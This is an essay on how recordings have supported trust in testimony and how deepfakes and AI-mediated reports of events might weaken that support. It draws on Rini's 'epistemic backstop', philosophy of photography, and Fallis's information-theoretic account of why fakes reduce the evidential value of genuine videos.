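# When recordings no longer settle disputes: trust in testimony and in AI reports of events

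## What did recordings do for trust in what people say?

Most of what anyone knows about history, science or yesterday's news comes from what other people tell them. Philosophers call a statement testimony when a person offers it to others as a reason to believe it. The term covers casual remarks as well as evidence given under oath. For about 150 years, people have also had recordings: photographs, audio and videos from devices that register light or sound from the event itself. When two people disagreed about what had happened, a recording could often settle the dispute.

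A deepfake is an image, audio file or video made or altered with machine learning to look or sound like a genuine recording. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Regina Rini (2020) described deepfakes as not yet entirely convincing. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo (2026) judged that they now reliably fool non-expert viewers on social media and in low-resolution video calls. People have also begun to hear about events from AI systems, which may describe, summarise, vouch for or change a video before anyone watches it. How much fabrication weakens trust in testimony depends on how recordings supported that trust. Rini argues that they did so mostly without being played.

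### When to believe what someone says

A person who tells others that something happened implies that she means it and that she knows what she is talking about. Rini calls these the norms of sincerity and competence. Someone who keeps breaking them gets a reputation as "a liar or an idiot", and fear of that reputation gives even people without good will a reason to comply. Her example is Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, who called himself "a fool" when asked to describe himself at a congressional hearing in February 2019, where he admitted passing on falsehoods for Trump.

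Philosophers use the word "defeater" for a reason that removes the support for a belief, such as a belief in what someone says. There are two main kinds. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, and then the owner tells her that he keeps no sheep there. This is a rebutting defeater, because it gives her a reason to think her belief is false. In another example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red and then learns from the superintendent that red lamps are shining on them. This is an undercutting defeater, because the visitor loses the reason for thinking the widgets are red, though they may still be. A genuine video that contradicts a witness rebuts the testimony. Knowing that somebody could have fabricated the video undercuts it as evidence and leaves open what happened.

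Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer may believe a speaker just because she has no reason for doubt (no "defeater"). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Nick Leonard compares two people who tell you that your team won last night. One is a friend and a reliable sports reporter, and the other is a stranger. You are plainly justified in believing the friend, but it is harder to say whether you are justified in believing the stranger. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not rest on more testimony. Global reductionists require reasons to trust testimony in general, while local reductionists require reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a defeater, much as she may believe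 what she sees.

Both positions have problems. Non-reductionism seems to permit a reader to believe an anonymous blogger she knows nothing about. Reductionism seems to forbid a three-year-old to believe her parents, since she has had no chance to check their record. It also has trouble explaining why a traveller is sensible to follow a passer-by's directions to his hotel. Global reductionism also runs into a regress. If I ask Bill to confirm that Alice tells the truth, I then have to ask Carly to confirm that Bill does, and the chain either returns to Alice or never ends. Hybrid views relax the requirement for positive reasons, for instance by applying it to adults but not to small children.

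Rini says that her argument does not depend on which side of this dispute is right. On the whole I think that is correct, though fabrication would weaken the two positions differently. If a recording is something other than one more person's word, the chain from Alice to Carly can stop there. A reductionist can also count the cameras in a street as a positive reason to believe a stranger's account of an accident there, and that reason weakens as soon as the cameras lose their authority. A non-reductionist loses nothing until doubts about speakers amount to a defeater, which can happen even if nobody feels the doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguish doubts a hearer actually has from doubts she ought to have on her evidence, and either kind can remove justification. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026)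 restates Rini's case for lawyers, starting from the reductionist premise that hearers must already have grounds for trusting a speaker. Her argument does not need that premise.

### The epistemic backstop

Rini argues that it is reasonable to rely on testimony partly because speakers have an incentive to be sincere and competent, which depends on the risk that others will find out when they are not. Recordings create that risk without relying on the honesty of the speaker or of a rival witness. They therefore help to make trust in testimony reasonable, including testimony that nobody ever checks. Rini calls this role the epistemic backstop. To explain why a recording should carry more weight than a statement in the first place, she draws on theories of photography on which looking at a photograph is more like seeing the scene than hearing about it.

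She distinguishes two ways the backstop works. One is acute correction, the use of a particular recording to expose or settle a disputed statement, and her main example is Richard Nixon. For more than a year, according to the Miller Center's *Smoking Gun*, Nixon told Americans that he had done nothing to interfere with the FBI's investigation of the Watergate break-in, the 1972 burglary of the Democratic Party's offices, and his aides repeated the denial. But he had installed a secret recording system in the Oval Office, and on 24 July 1974 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he must hand over the tapes. On the tape of 23 June 1972, released on 5 August 1974 according to Watergate.info's *The Smoking Gun Tape*, Nixon orders the CIA to obstruct the FBI. Republicans in Congress who had defended him then told him to resign or face impeachment, and he resigned on 9 August.

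Rini draws attention to Nixon's aides and loyalists, who had vouched for him and felt betrayed. The tape persuaded people whose loyalty should have made them the hardest to persuade. But the case fits her wider theory awkwardly, because Nixon had ordered the microphones himself and lied anyway. Presumably he expected to keep the tapes private, and a recording deters a liar only to the extent that he thinks it will come out.

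Acute correction can apply even when no one is lying. When John Kennedy was shot in 1963, there were thousands of witnesses, and they disagreed about where the shots came from. Abraham Zapruder's home movie gave investigators an independent record to compare with the conflicting accounts, which helped them build a single narrative. Not everyone accepted it. Rini notes in a footnote that the journalist Max Holland has argued that the first shot, which missed, came before Zapruder started his camera. If he is right, the film was accurate about what it showed, but the official inquiry wrongly assumed that it covered the whole event. The inquiry therefore squeezed three shots into too little time, which produced inconsistencies that conspiracy theorists seized on.

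The other half of the backstop is passive regulation, the pressure to speak truthfully that comes from knowing a recording may exist. Rini's example involves no recording. In May 2017 Trump dismissed James Comey, the director of the FBI, who alleged that the dismissal was retaliation for refusing to help suppress an investigation. On 12 May Trump wrote on Twitter that Comey "better hope" there were no "tapes" of their conversations. On 8 June Comey told the Senate Intelligence Committee, "Lordy, I hope there are tapes" (Abramson, 2017, *‘Lordy’ Does James Comey Hope President Trump Has Tapes of Their Conversations*), and he invited Trump to release them all. Two weeks later Trump wrote that he had made no recordings and had none.

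Many observers took this as a point against Trump and in Comey's favour. Rini's explanation is that an FBI director would know the Nixon precedent and choose his words in case tapes surfaced, so Trump's hint reminded the public why Comey had reason to be truthful. The episode shows audiences reasoning as her theory describes, but it doesn't show whether the thought of tapes changed what Comey said. Rini writes only that it "presumably" had its effect. Comey also had support from an older form of testimony, the memos he had written after the meetings, which PBS's *Comey says, 'Lordy, I hope there are tapes'* (2017) noted at the time.

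Rini limits the claim to public events. Most people do not expect anyone to record what they say at home, so the backstop does little to support testimony about private life. On a city street, they can expect security cameras and strangers' phones. The claim covers ordinary people as well as famous ones. Zapruder was filming a president, but his film corrected the accounts of ordinary bystanders. Rini told Zan Boag, in an interview for the magazine *New Philosopher* after the 2020 US election, that even if nobody filmed her telling you what happened on the corner last Thursday, somebody may have filmed what happened there.

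### Why the threat matters more than the tape

She thinks passive regulation is the more important of the two functions, largely because it affects more statements. Acute correction requires a dispute, a recording of the right moment and someone willing to produce it, whereas passive regulation influences every statement about an event that somebody might have filmed, and does so before the speaker says anything.

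A small calculation makes the mechanism plain. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose a speaker weighs what a lie would gain against what exposure would cost. The lie deters itself when

(chance of being recorded) × (chance the recording is believed) × (penalty) > gain.

Suppose a speaker gains 10 from a lie, has a 0.5 chance of being recorded, and faces a penalty of 50 if the audience believes the recording. If audiences believe recordings nine times in ten, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.9 × 50 = 22.5, which outweighs the gain. If they believe recordings three times in ten, the expected penalty is only 7.5, so the speaker is better off lying. The threshold is four times in ten. Belief can fall below it without any change in the number of cameras, and without anyone faking a recording of this speaker. To restore deterrence when audiences believe recordings three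 times in ten, the penalty would have to rise above about 67, or the chance of being recorded above two in three.

Small lies can become worth telling sooner than large ones. Suppose an exaggeration gains 2 and carries a penalty of 5, because people forgive exaggeration. With the same chance of being recorded, the penalty stops deterring it once belief in recordings falls below 0.8, when the large lie is still not worth telling. This fits what Rini told Boag. She expects that, with one safeguard fewer, people would indulge the ordinary tendency to exaggerate and bend the truth a little in their own favour, rather than become a population of scheming politicians.

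The formula leaves out people who tell the truth from habit or conscience. It also assumes that only liars face the penalty. If a fabricated video can ruin an honest witness, honesty protects people less than it did, which further weakens the incentive to tell the truth.

### Backstop crises

Rini argues that a series of "backstop crises" would reduce belief in recordings. These are public disputes in which a recording that would once have settled the matter is plausibly called fake. She asks the reader to imagine Nixon claiming that his enemies had synthesised the voice on the tape. In 1974 nobody would have taken that seriously. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, and she released an audio recording from her phone. His denial was weaker than the one imagined for Nixon. He conceded that the voice perhaps resembled his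 but said he could not tell, since he heard his own voice only through his body. The public still did not believe him, and he quickly resigned.

Rini then imagines a tape from late in the 2020 campaign on which Trump seems to collude with Russian agents. Trump calls it a fabrication. Rini, no admirer of his, writes that she would seriously doubt such a tape, because so many people would have had a motive to fake it. In a further scenario, a politician says something offensive on a live video call, and the staff insist that the caller was an actor wearing the politician's digital face. Experts would argue over blinks and lip movements for weeks, and opinion would probably divide by party. Two legal scholars, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. How large that advantage is in practice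 is a question for experiments.

A real case like this had already occurred when she wrote. In late 2018 President Ali Bongo of Gabon, unseen since a stroke, appeared in a video that some opponents called machine-generated. That now seems unlikely, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

She predicts that the decline then happens in stages. After enough crises, recordings stop working as acute correctors, because people can always deny that they are real. Speakers notice this and stop worrying that a recording will catch them out, since they can cry "Deepfake!" and, as she remarks, might even be right. It becomes less reasonable to expect strangers to be usually sincere and competent, so trust in them declines too.

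This is why Rini fears general distrust more than successful deception. A viewer who falls for a fake holds one false belief, and somebody may correct it. General distrust extends to genuine recordings too, and debunking does not cure it, because each exposed fake is further proof that fakes exist. In the terms used earlier, this distrust is an undercutting defeater that rests on a true premise. In *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Dan Cavedon-Taylor reads Rini's claim in much this way. On his reading, the spread of deepfakes is a reason people ought to heed before they rely on recordings as they used to. Rini told Boag that the public fight over whether to trust a video "is the whole problem", whatever the eventual verdict.

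### What is argument and what is conjecture

Acute correction is the documented part of this account, since recordings did expose Nixon and Fukuda. It is also hard to dispute, on logical grounds, that a hearer has more reason to trust a speaker who knows that what they say can be independently checked.

Much of the rest is conjecture about behaviour. Rini suspects that false testimony has "declined significantly" since recording became widespread, but she offers no measurement. One would be difficult to get because undetected lies don't appear in the record, and newspapers, policing and record-keeping changed over the same decades. The passive effect of recording may be large or slight. Her forecast of decline is also conjecture, and she calls her claims about the consequences of backstop crises "speculative and somewhat vague". Her evidence after the 2020 election was a few Twitter debates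 in which people asked whether a real video might be a deepfake. She also had to explain why decades of Photoshop had not already done the damage, and part of her answer is that people could still use video to check photographs.

Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, questions whether testimony needs such a backstop. Perhaps people calibrate different sources of testimony against one another, and testimony can be reliable without recordings as a foundation. If so, it would be no great disaster if recordings became one more kind of testimony. The Comey affair gives this view some support, since there were memos to weigh and a record of conduct on both sides. The Kennedy assassination counts against it, since comparing the accounts of thousands of witnesses did not yield a single story. How much would be lost probably depends on how many independent witnesses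 an event has and how well they could see it.

### When an AI system stands in between

Rini was thinking of people who see or hear a recording themselves, but people increasingly receive AI-mediated testimony instead. This is a report of events that reaches a person through an AI system that describes, summarises, authenticates or alters the evidence. A blind man points his phone at a junction and an app describes the van blocking the crossing. A resident who missed a three-hour council meeting reads an assistant's half-page summary of the video. A woman receives a clip of her mayor taking a bribe and asks a chatbot whether it is genuine. A driver photographs the car that hit his, and software in the phone sharpens the blurred number plate before he sees the picture.

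The last case shows how hard it is to define a fake. Habgood-Coote counts any photograph or video as a deepfake if deep learning helped to produce it, and accepts the odd consequence that a camera with a learned autofocus makes deepfakes. Diamantis and colleagues use the word for media that show events that never happened and that pass for camera recordings. Cavedon-Taylor objects to making falsehood part of the definition, because deepfakes can represent events accurately. Every digit on the sharpened number plate may be correct, but the driver can no longer be sure that each one came from light reflected off the car.

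People relied on intermediaries long before AI. In August 1974, the White House released a transcript of one of Nixon's taped conversations (Miller Center, *The Smoking Gun*, 2023), and its readers relied on whoever had typed it. But the transcript could be checked against the tape, and the conversation later became Exhibit 1 in the trial of Nixon's former attorney general, John Mitchell. A reader who doubts an AI summary of a meeting can check it the same way only if the original video is still available and she has reason to believe it.

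## Why did a photograph count for more than someone's word?

Whoever typed the White House transcript could mishear a word or leave one out. The Oval Office recorder could also go wrong, for instance because of a bad microphone, but what it recorded did not depend on what anyone believed Nixon had said. Philosophers have mostly studied this difference by comparing photographs with paintings and drawings. Rini thinks their conclusions plausibly hold for audio and video too.

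One of her examples is Queen Victoria's Pekingese, called Looty because British troops had looted the dog from the Chinese emperor's Summer Palace. Friedrich Wilhelm Keyl painted Looty in 1861, and William Bambridge photographed her in 1865. Someone who learns about Looty from the painting relies on Keyl's skill and honesty, much as if he had described the dog in a letter. Someone looking at the photograph doesn't seem to have to rely on Bambridge in this way.

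The other example is a painting that Rini saw in Berlin, Leo von Klenze's *The Temple of Concordia at Agrigento* (1857). She had been to Agrigento, in Sicily, and something about the picture looked wrong to her, though she couldn't say what. She later found out why from a photograph of the temple. The scene in the painting can't be seen from anywhere, because Klenze had moved the temple in relation to the city to improve the composition. After seeing the photograph, she trusted her memory over the painting.

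It isn't obvious why a photograph should have counted for more than someone's word, since photographers choose their moment and angle, as painters do. Philosophers disagree about how much of a photograph's authority comes from the camera and how much from the people who build cameras, use them and look at the results. Their accounts therefore differ on what fabrication threatens.

### Seeing the dog herself

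Kendall Walton gave the boldest answer in *Transparent Pictures* (1984). On his view, someone who looks at Bambridge's photograph literally sees Looty across time, just as an astronomer with a telescope sees a star across a great distance. Walton therefore called photographs "transparent", and he warned readers not to weaken the claim, writing that "we see, quite literally, our dead relatives themselves".

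Walton's argument starts from how pictures depend on their subjects. If Looty had been asleep, the photograph would have looked different. A careful painting may also depend on its subject, but only through the painter's beliefs. Walton imagines an explorer who returns from the jungle with pictures of a dinosaur. Anyone convinced by sketches is relying on the explorer's belief that he saw a dinosaur, whereas photographs would show a dinosaur whatever he believed.

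Walton adds that photographs preserve real likenesses between things. A viewer may mistake a photographed pear for an apple but not for a bear, whereas a reader may easily mistake the word "pear" for "bear". So a machine that printed accurate descriptions of a scene would not let anyone see the scene, even if nobody's beliefs influenced the descriptions.

Few philosophers accept that anyone can now see Looty, a dog who died in the nineteenth century, by looking at a photograph. Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll objected that people who see a thing know roughly where it is, and viewers can't learn Looty's whereabouts from the photograph. Walton replied that someone can see a carnation through a long series of mirrors without having any idea where it is. In *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, Cohen and Meskin repaired the objection by dropping the requirement about what the viewer knows.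 They argue that seeing a thing requires the process that produces the image to respond to the thing's location. Moving the carnation changes the image in the mirrors, but carrying a photograph of Looty around the room doesn't change the image of the dog. By this test, nobody sees Looty through a photograph or an event through live television.

The dispute continues. *Seeing Through Photographs* (2021) defends Walton's thesis, and Yetter-Chappell (2018) extends it to shadows and some paintings. If she is right, literal seeing no longer clearly distinguishes photographs from handmade pictures.

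Catharine Abell raises an objection that matters more for this question in *The Epistemic Value of Photographs*. She doubts that transparency could explain why photographs are good evidence, and Rini acknowledges that Walton was not trying to explain this. Short-sighted and colour-blind people see things too, and their sight is unreliable in some respects. Even if photographs let people see the past, that doesn't explain why they let people see it well. Independence from belief isn't enough either. People who misjudge the size of a disc in a visual illusion still open their fingers to the right width when they reach for it, so an artist may sometimes draw a scene without relying on his beliefs about it. A doodle of a crime scene made this way would still be much worse evidence than a photograph.

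### Information and who can use it

Cohen and Meskin's own account doesn't depend on literal seeing. They say that one thing carries information about another when there is an objective probabilistic link between them, meaning one that holds whether or not anyone believes in it. For example, a room is much more likely to be at 72°F when a working thermometer in it reads 72°F than when it doesn't, and a change in the room's temperature would change the reading.

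Cohen and Meskin hold that ordinary sight carries information about how things look only when it also carries information about where they are in relation to the viewer. They call photographs "spatially agnostic informants" because photographs carry information about how things look without information about where they are in relation to the viewer. This makes photographs less informative than sight but much less demanding. Rini could check how the temple stood in relation to the city without travelling to a place from which she could see either.

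An accurate portrait also carries information about how its subject looks, so the account must also explain why people trust photographs more than portraits. Cohen and Meskin argue that the difference lies in what viewers believe about each type of picture. Viewers who recognise a picture as a photograph believe that photographs in general carry information about how things look, whereas they recognise an accurate portrait only as a portrait, and know that many portraits don't carry that information. Birdwatchers' trust in the illustrations in bird guides supports this explanation, because they recognise those illustrations as a type they consider reliable.

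Part of a photograph's authority therefore depends on what viewers believe about photographs as a class, and Cohen and Meskin regard those beliefs as a product of history and psychology. Cavedon-Taylor imagined a world whose inhabitants take photographs but don't treat them as sources of information about how things look. *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, a reply to his criticism, grants that photographs would have some epistemic value there, but holds that people give weight to a picture as evidence only if they recognise it as belonging to a type they believe to be informative. Convincing fakes could therefore lead people to stop giving weight to a genuine video, even though the video itself is unchanged. Don Fallis argues that such fakes also reduce the information that videos carry.

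Abell has a good counterexample to Cohen and Meskin. Newspaper readers recognise court drawings as a type and expect them to be informative, but they would still rather have a photograph of the courtroom. Something about the photograph itself must explain this preference, beyond viewers recognising it as a type they trust.

### Standard machines

Abell argues that photographs are usually both more reliable and richer than handmade pictures. A process is more reliable the more different things would have to be for its pictures to come out wrong. She states this formally as a distance between possible worlds. A picture is richer the more features of its subject it shows that would have looked different in the picture if they had been different in fact. A portrait that would have changed if a single hair on the woman's head had been a different shape is richer than one that would have changed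 only if she had been bald. The two qualities are separate, and people need them in different proportions. Someone who wants to know whether a galloping horse ever has all its hooves off the ground needs a reliable picture, while a detective looking for clues that nobody has noticed yet needs one that is also rich.

Handmade pictures are less rich than photographs because an artist puts down one detail at a time, and the scene may change while he works. Most cameras record the whole scene at once. Handmade pictures are also less reliable, because artists sometimes mean to misrepresent, and those who mean to be accurate may lack the skill. Photographers have the same range of motives but fewer ways to act on them, since the process is mostly automatic and cameras mostly do the same job. Abell notes that manufacturers standardised the function of cameras but not their workings. Film and digital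 cameras work differently, but nearly all of them produce an accurate picture of the same scene. She regards this as a contingent fact about what manufacturers chose to build, presumably because their customers preferred accuracy.

Habgood-Coote describes a case in which those choices served some people worse than others. Until the 1980s, manufacturers set up film and developing processes to render white skin accurately. Printers' colour reference charts showed pale white women, and the charts were called "Shirleys" after the first model. Photographs of people with darker skin came out with the wrong tones, and shadows that were not in the scene often hid their faces. Abell's account can accommodate this, because she allows a process to be reliable about shape and unreliable about colour. But the case shows that a standard process can repeat the same error in millions of pictures and go uncorrected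 for decades.

Abell's treatment of digital manipulation is less satisfying. She says that someone who retouches a photograph pixel by pixel breaks the picture's dependence on the scene, so the result is no longer purely photographic. It follows that retouching doesn't change the value of real photographs, and by the same reasoning a wholly synthetic video doesn't change the value of real ones, because it was never a recording. This use of the words is consistent, but it gives little help to a viewer who has a file and doesn't know which kind it is. Abell accepts that viewers will credit seamless fakes with a value they lack.

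### When everything works as it should

Robert Hopkins, in *Factive Pictorial Experience*, tries to explain the closeness Walton felt to photographed things without claiming that anyone actually sees them. He calls a mental state "factive" if it cannot misrepresent. For example, a person can see that a bus is full only if it is full; someone who gets it wrong only seemed to see it. People also see things in pictures, as when they look at marks on paper and suddenly see a dog in them. Hopkins claims that what people see in a photograph taken on film really was so, provided every part of the process worked as it should.

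Hopkins looks for standards that engineers could state without mentioning accuracy, because the claim would be empty if "worked as it should" just meant "produced an accurate picture". The shutter should let in enough light to form a pattern on the film, but not so much that the pattern washes out. The lens should bring light from the subject into focus. The developer should leave the film in the chemicals for long enough. Even viewers should see a blurred outline in a blurred photograph, whatever they conclude about the object's real outline. Familiar errors such as overexposure or airbrushing happen when someone or something fails to meet one of these standards.

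Painting has no comparable standards. When Klenze moved the temple in his painting, his brushes and paints worked as they should, and a painter is free to improve a view. He would have broken a rule only if he had been obliged to paint what was there, and that rule is defined directly in terms of the facts.

Viewers usually cannot tell whether everything worked. Hopkins admits that they gamble on it, but he thinks the gamble is reasonable because people have no certainty about anything else either. Rini worries about the version of his view in which a photograph is reliable only if what viewers see in it fits with perfect general knowledge of the world. Viewers cannot know that they meet that condition, so the account seems to encourage doubt about every actual photograph.

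Hopkins thought that unaltered pictures would keep their special status despite digital manipulation, but that viewers could not benefit from it if they couldn't tell which pictures were unaltered. He was more interested in a problem that arises without any tampering. In many digital cameras, each point on the sensor registers only one colour and software estimates the rest from neighbouring points, so a camera can work as designed and still get a colour wrong. Hopkins thought this threat was limited, but that there might be more such estimation in future. When a phone sharpens a number plate by filling in digits that the lens did not resolve, it is estimating what the driver wants to know.

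### Looking and being told

Dan Cavedon-Taylor (2013) argues in *Photographically based knowledge* that photographs give perceptual knowledge, the kind people get by looking, while handmade pictures give testimonial knowledge. Rini adopts this account for recordings in general. People believe what they see in a photograph unless they have a reason not to, and that belief needs less support to be rational than belief in what somebody says.

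The philosopher Richard Moran compares photographs with spoken reports in a passage that Cavedon-Taylor quotes in his later survey. Suppose a man shows you a photograph of something that happened in a park, and you then learn that he isn't offering it as a true record. The photograph is as good a document as it was before. But if he had told you about the event and you then learned that he wasn't asserting any of it, you would have no reason left to believe it. So some reasons to doubt testimony are not reasons to doubt a photograph. Photographs can also show what the photographer never noticed, such as a stranger pulling a face in the background.

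In his survey, Cavedon-Taylor says that people also accept testimony spontaneously and by default, though he notes that reductionists would disagree. If he is right, default belief cannot set photographs apart, so the difference must lie in what a viewer may ignore, above all the sincerity of the person holding the picture.

### Demotion

Rini fears that after enough backstop crises, people would treat recordings as testimonial evidence rather than perceptual evidence. A video would become "only as reliable as the reputation of its creator", or no better than a painting, and partisans could dismiss it as they dismiss each other's claims. As one more piece of testimony, it could no longer correct other testimony with any special authority. In Moran's example, once anyone can synthesise a scene in a park, learning that the photographer doesn't stand behind his picture becomes an excellent reason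 to doubt it.

If people trusted a video only as much as they trusted its maker, those whose word others already discount would lose the most. Rini points out that reliable video has sometimes let members of marginalised groups confront a public that did not believe them, as when bystanders filmed police violence against Black people in the United States.

Some people might welcome the change because they think nobody should have trusted recordings so much. Skilled fakers could always produce a convincing film, given time and money. Rini replies that people would lose much of their knowledge if they accepted only nearly infallible sources. She adds that even those who disagree should worry about the transition, since nobody alive in the developed world has practised judging public events without recordings.

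Cavedon-Taylor had considered a similar decline in still photographs but expected a different result. If awareness of digital manipulation destroyed trust in photographs, he suggested, viewers would need positive reasons to think that a given photograph came from a reliable process, so their knowledge would rest on inference rather than testimony. The distinction matters for security footage. Perhaps nobody was watching when a camera above a shop door recorded a theft. A viewer who treats the footage as testimony has to find a person to trust, perhaps the shopkeeper, while one who relies on inference can consider how the system stores its files and whether a camera across the street shows the same man. Inference takes more work, but it lets viewers make some use of footage that nobody vouches for. Habgood-Coote notes that the two outcomes are not sharply distinct for reductionists, because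 they already derive trust in testimony from inference.

The argument that recordings have lost their special status can also start from trust in the technology. On this version, people are entitled to believe recordings by default because they trust recording devices. Deepfakes undermine that trust, so people lose the entitlement. How credible a recording is then depends partly on how credible its source is, as with a handmade picture. The argument is harder to apply when people distrust recordings more than the number of fakes warrants. Such suspicion may stop a viewer believing a video, but it is less clear that it makes her wrong to believe it.

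### Were people trusting cameras or each other?

Habgood-Coote thinks Rini and the philosophers she draws on offer a false choice between finding something out by looking and taking one person's word for it, because people often rely on a whole group instead. He borrows from Sandy Goldberg's work on instruments such as thermometers and scales. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on people having designed, made and maintained it properly, even though she trusts no particular person. Her belief about the temperature is justified if they kept to appropriate standards. Otherwise it is unjustified, even if it happens to be true, and she is entitled to complain to them.

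On this view, recordings have authority because the people who make, edit and publish them mostly follow norms of accuracy. Habgood-Coote quotes Dominic Lopes on why digital photography brought no catastrophe: in the practices where photographs serve as evidence, manipulation "is unprofessional, and is punished". A deceptive deepfake violates these norms, as people already did by cutting videos misleadingly, slowing them down or showing them out of context. Each violation makes belief in recordings somewhat less secure, but recordings remain the same kind of evidence.

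He supports this with a history of photographic manipulation, much of it from Mia Fineman's *Faking It*. Early film could not capture sky and land in one exposure, so nineteenth-century photographers combined negatives, and many reused the same sky. William Mumler sold photographs of ghosts made by multiple exposure. After his trial in 1869, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871, after the fall of the Paris Commune, Eugène Appert photographed actors in the poses of executioners and victims, replaced their heads with those of real communards, and set them against real streets. He sold the results with dates and lists of names.

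Newspapers were no stricter. American and European printers routinely altered pictures by hand, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody fakes". Filmmakers used toy boats to represent naval battles of the Spanish-American War. According to the historian Andie Tucher, the change came from journalists themselves. By the late 1890s reporters had begun to define themselves by their commitment to fact, and "fake", which had been a neutral word for a technique, became an insult. News photographers later used it against colleagues who manipulated pictures. The *New York Evening Graphic* still printed composite scenes in the 1920s, but by then this broke the rules.

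This history counts against any claim that recordings were trustworthy until machine learning arrived. It also fits the dates better than an explanation based only on how cameras work, since cameras worked much the same way before and after photographers came to think retouching was wrong. Habgood-Coote also concludes from it that anyone who says deepfakes break the norms badly enough to destroy knowledge from recordings has to say the same about most of the history of photography.

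That last step is less secure. Most of his examples are still pictures, and many took a studio and skill to make. Norms also need enforcement, so somebody has to catch the offender. A newspaper can dismiss a photographer, but it's hard to say who could punish an anonymous account that posts a synthetic video and then disappears. Several of the recordings that mattered most were not professional work. Abraham Zapruder was an amateur, and the reporter who recorded Junichi Fukuda was using her phone to document her own harassment. People believed these recordings at least partly because they would have been so hard to fake. Habgood-Coote himself relied on that difficulty when he described the deepfakes of 2022 as crude, with President Zelensky's head off-centre on his neck. Siwei Lyu judges that fakes now reliably fool non-experts, so that part of Habgood-Coote's case is out of date.

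Recordings probably had authority because most people couldn't fabricate a film and norms restrained those who could. As fabrication gets easier, trust in recordings depends more on those norms, including in places where nobody has ever enforced them.

### Why trust survived Photoshop

Rini raises an objection to her own argument. People have long known that photographs can be misleading and still trust each other's testimony and pictures well enough, so perhaps they will adjust to deepfakes too. She strengthens the objection by tracing the problem back to well before Photoshop.

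In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, vouched in print for photographs of fairies that two girls had taken at Cottingley in West Yorkshire. Kodak's technicians would not certify the pictures, but they found no signs of faking. Conan Doyle considered whether the girls had drawn the fairies on card and posed them. He dismissed the idea because people who knew the girl suspected of drawing them thought her frank, and because an investigator who tested her drawing found her fairies poor. Sixty years later the women admitted that they had photographed card drawings, though they maintained that there had been real fairies as well. The camera had accurately recorded a staged scene, and nothing in the pictures settled whether the fairies were real. Conan Doyle reached the wrong conclusion because he relied on the photographer's character and abilities, which is how Rini expects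 everyone to judge recordings in future.

Stalin had teams that removed disgraced colleagues from photographs with scalpel and airbrush. A picture from 1926 showed him with three other men, who disappeared from successive versions until he stood alone. Rini describes the final version as more a painting than a photograph.

Rini has four replies to the objection. The first is that video grips people more than still photographs do, because it unfolds over time as experience does, so people may be more shocked to discover that it is unreliable. This guess about psychology may explain why people would be upset, but not why they would fail to adjust afterwards.

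Rini's second reply concerns fabrication on demand. In 2016 a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Donald Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm. The campaign answered that more than 100 cameras and reporters had been present and none had captured it. Journalists then found two videos, from different angles, that did. The videos were convincing because nobody thought that anyone could fake matching footage overnight. Rini expected this assumption to fail, and she was right to single it out, because it made "show us the tape" a fair challenge. Two videos from unconnected people would still be harder to dismiss than one, but a sceptic would now ask who supplied them, a question that hardly came up in 2016.

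The third reply is that machine learning allows mass production. Propagandists could flood the public with conflicting videos of the same event so that people give up on judging any of them. Rini concedes that this applies to still photographs too, so it doesn't show that video is special. The newspapers of the 1890s are also a partial precedent, because their readers saw altered pictures every day and trust recovered, but only after a fairly small number of identifiable publishers and photographers changed their habits.

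The fourth reply, which Rini thinks may be the most important, is that people could live with doubtful photographs because they had video to check them against. In late 2019 a photograph circulated on Twitter that seemed to show Joe Biden sucking his wife's finger on stage at a rally. The journalist Luke Darby knew that it might be doctored and looked for a video of the event, which showed something only slightly less odd. If people normally handle suspicious photographs this way, then trust survived Photoshop because video was available as a check. Photographs may already have come to count for no more than testimony, with few people noticing because video supported both.

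Rini's reply cannot be the whole explanation. The *Whole Earth Review* announced "the end of photography as evidence of anything" in 1985, over an image of a UFO that it had digitally retouched. Readers went on believing news photographs for years after that, even though few bystanders carried anything that could film and most of the photographs had no video to back them up. Habgood-Coote's explanation, that newspapers punished photographers who cheated and readers relied on that, fits this period better. Rini's reply fits the later years, when almost any public event might be on somebody's phone.

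To the extent that she was right, the problem has since grown worse. Someone who fakes a photograph of a candidate at a rally can now also fake the video that would once have exposed it, so anyone who checks may find a clip that matches. A journalist in Darby's position would have to look for footage from a broadcaster or agency that was at the rally, and believe it because of who shot it. Rini would call this the demotion she predicted, while Habgood-Coote would say that newspaper readers have been judging pictures by their source for a century.

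## How much evidence is left in a recording that could be fabricated?

A clip that matches a suspicious photograph gives a journalist some evidence, even if one person could have made both. How much evidence it gives depends on how often such clips turn up when the event they show never happened. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis based his account of the harm of deepfakes on this frequency. He asked what viewers could still learn from recordings themselves, whereas Rini worried mainly about what people would say once recordings lost their authority.

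### Why fakes weaken genuine videos

Fallis took his definition of information from Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies how signals work among animals and people. A signal carries the information that something is so if the signal is more likely to occur when it is so than when it isn't. Let S be an event and R a video of it. The video carries the information that the event happened when

P(R | S) > P(R | not-S).

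How much information a video carries about an event depends on how likely the video is to exist if the event happened, compared with how likely it is to exist if the event didn't happen. The higher the first probability is relative to the second, the more information the video carries. Information in this sense can be false. A convincing fake video of a bribe carries the information that somebody took one, even if nobody did.

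Keith Raymond Harris's *Real Fakes* (2022) discusses Fallis's analogy between videos and snakes. Coral snakes are venomous and have bright bands of colour, and some harmless king snakes have similar bands. Where no king snakes live, the bands are excellent evidence of venom. Once king snakes move in, the bands are weaker evidence, even though the coral snakes haven't changed.

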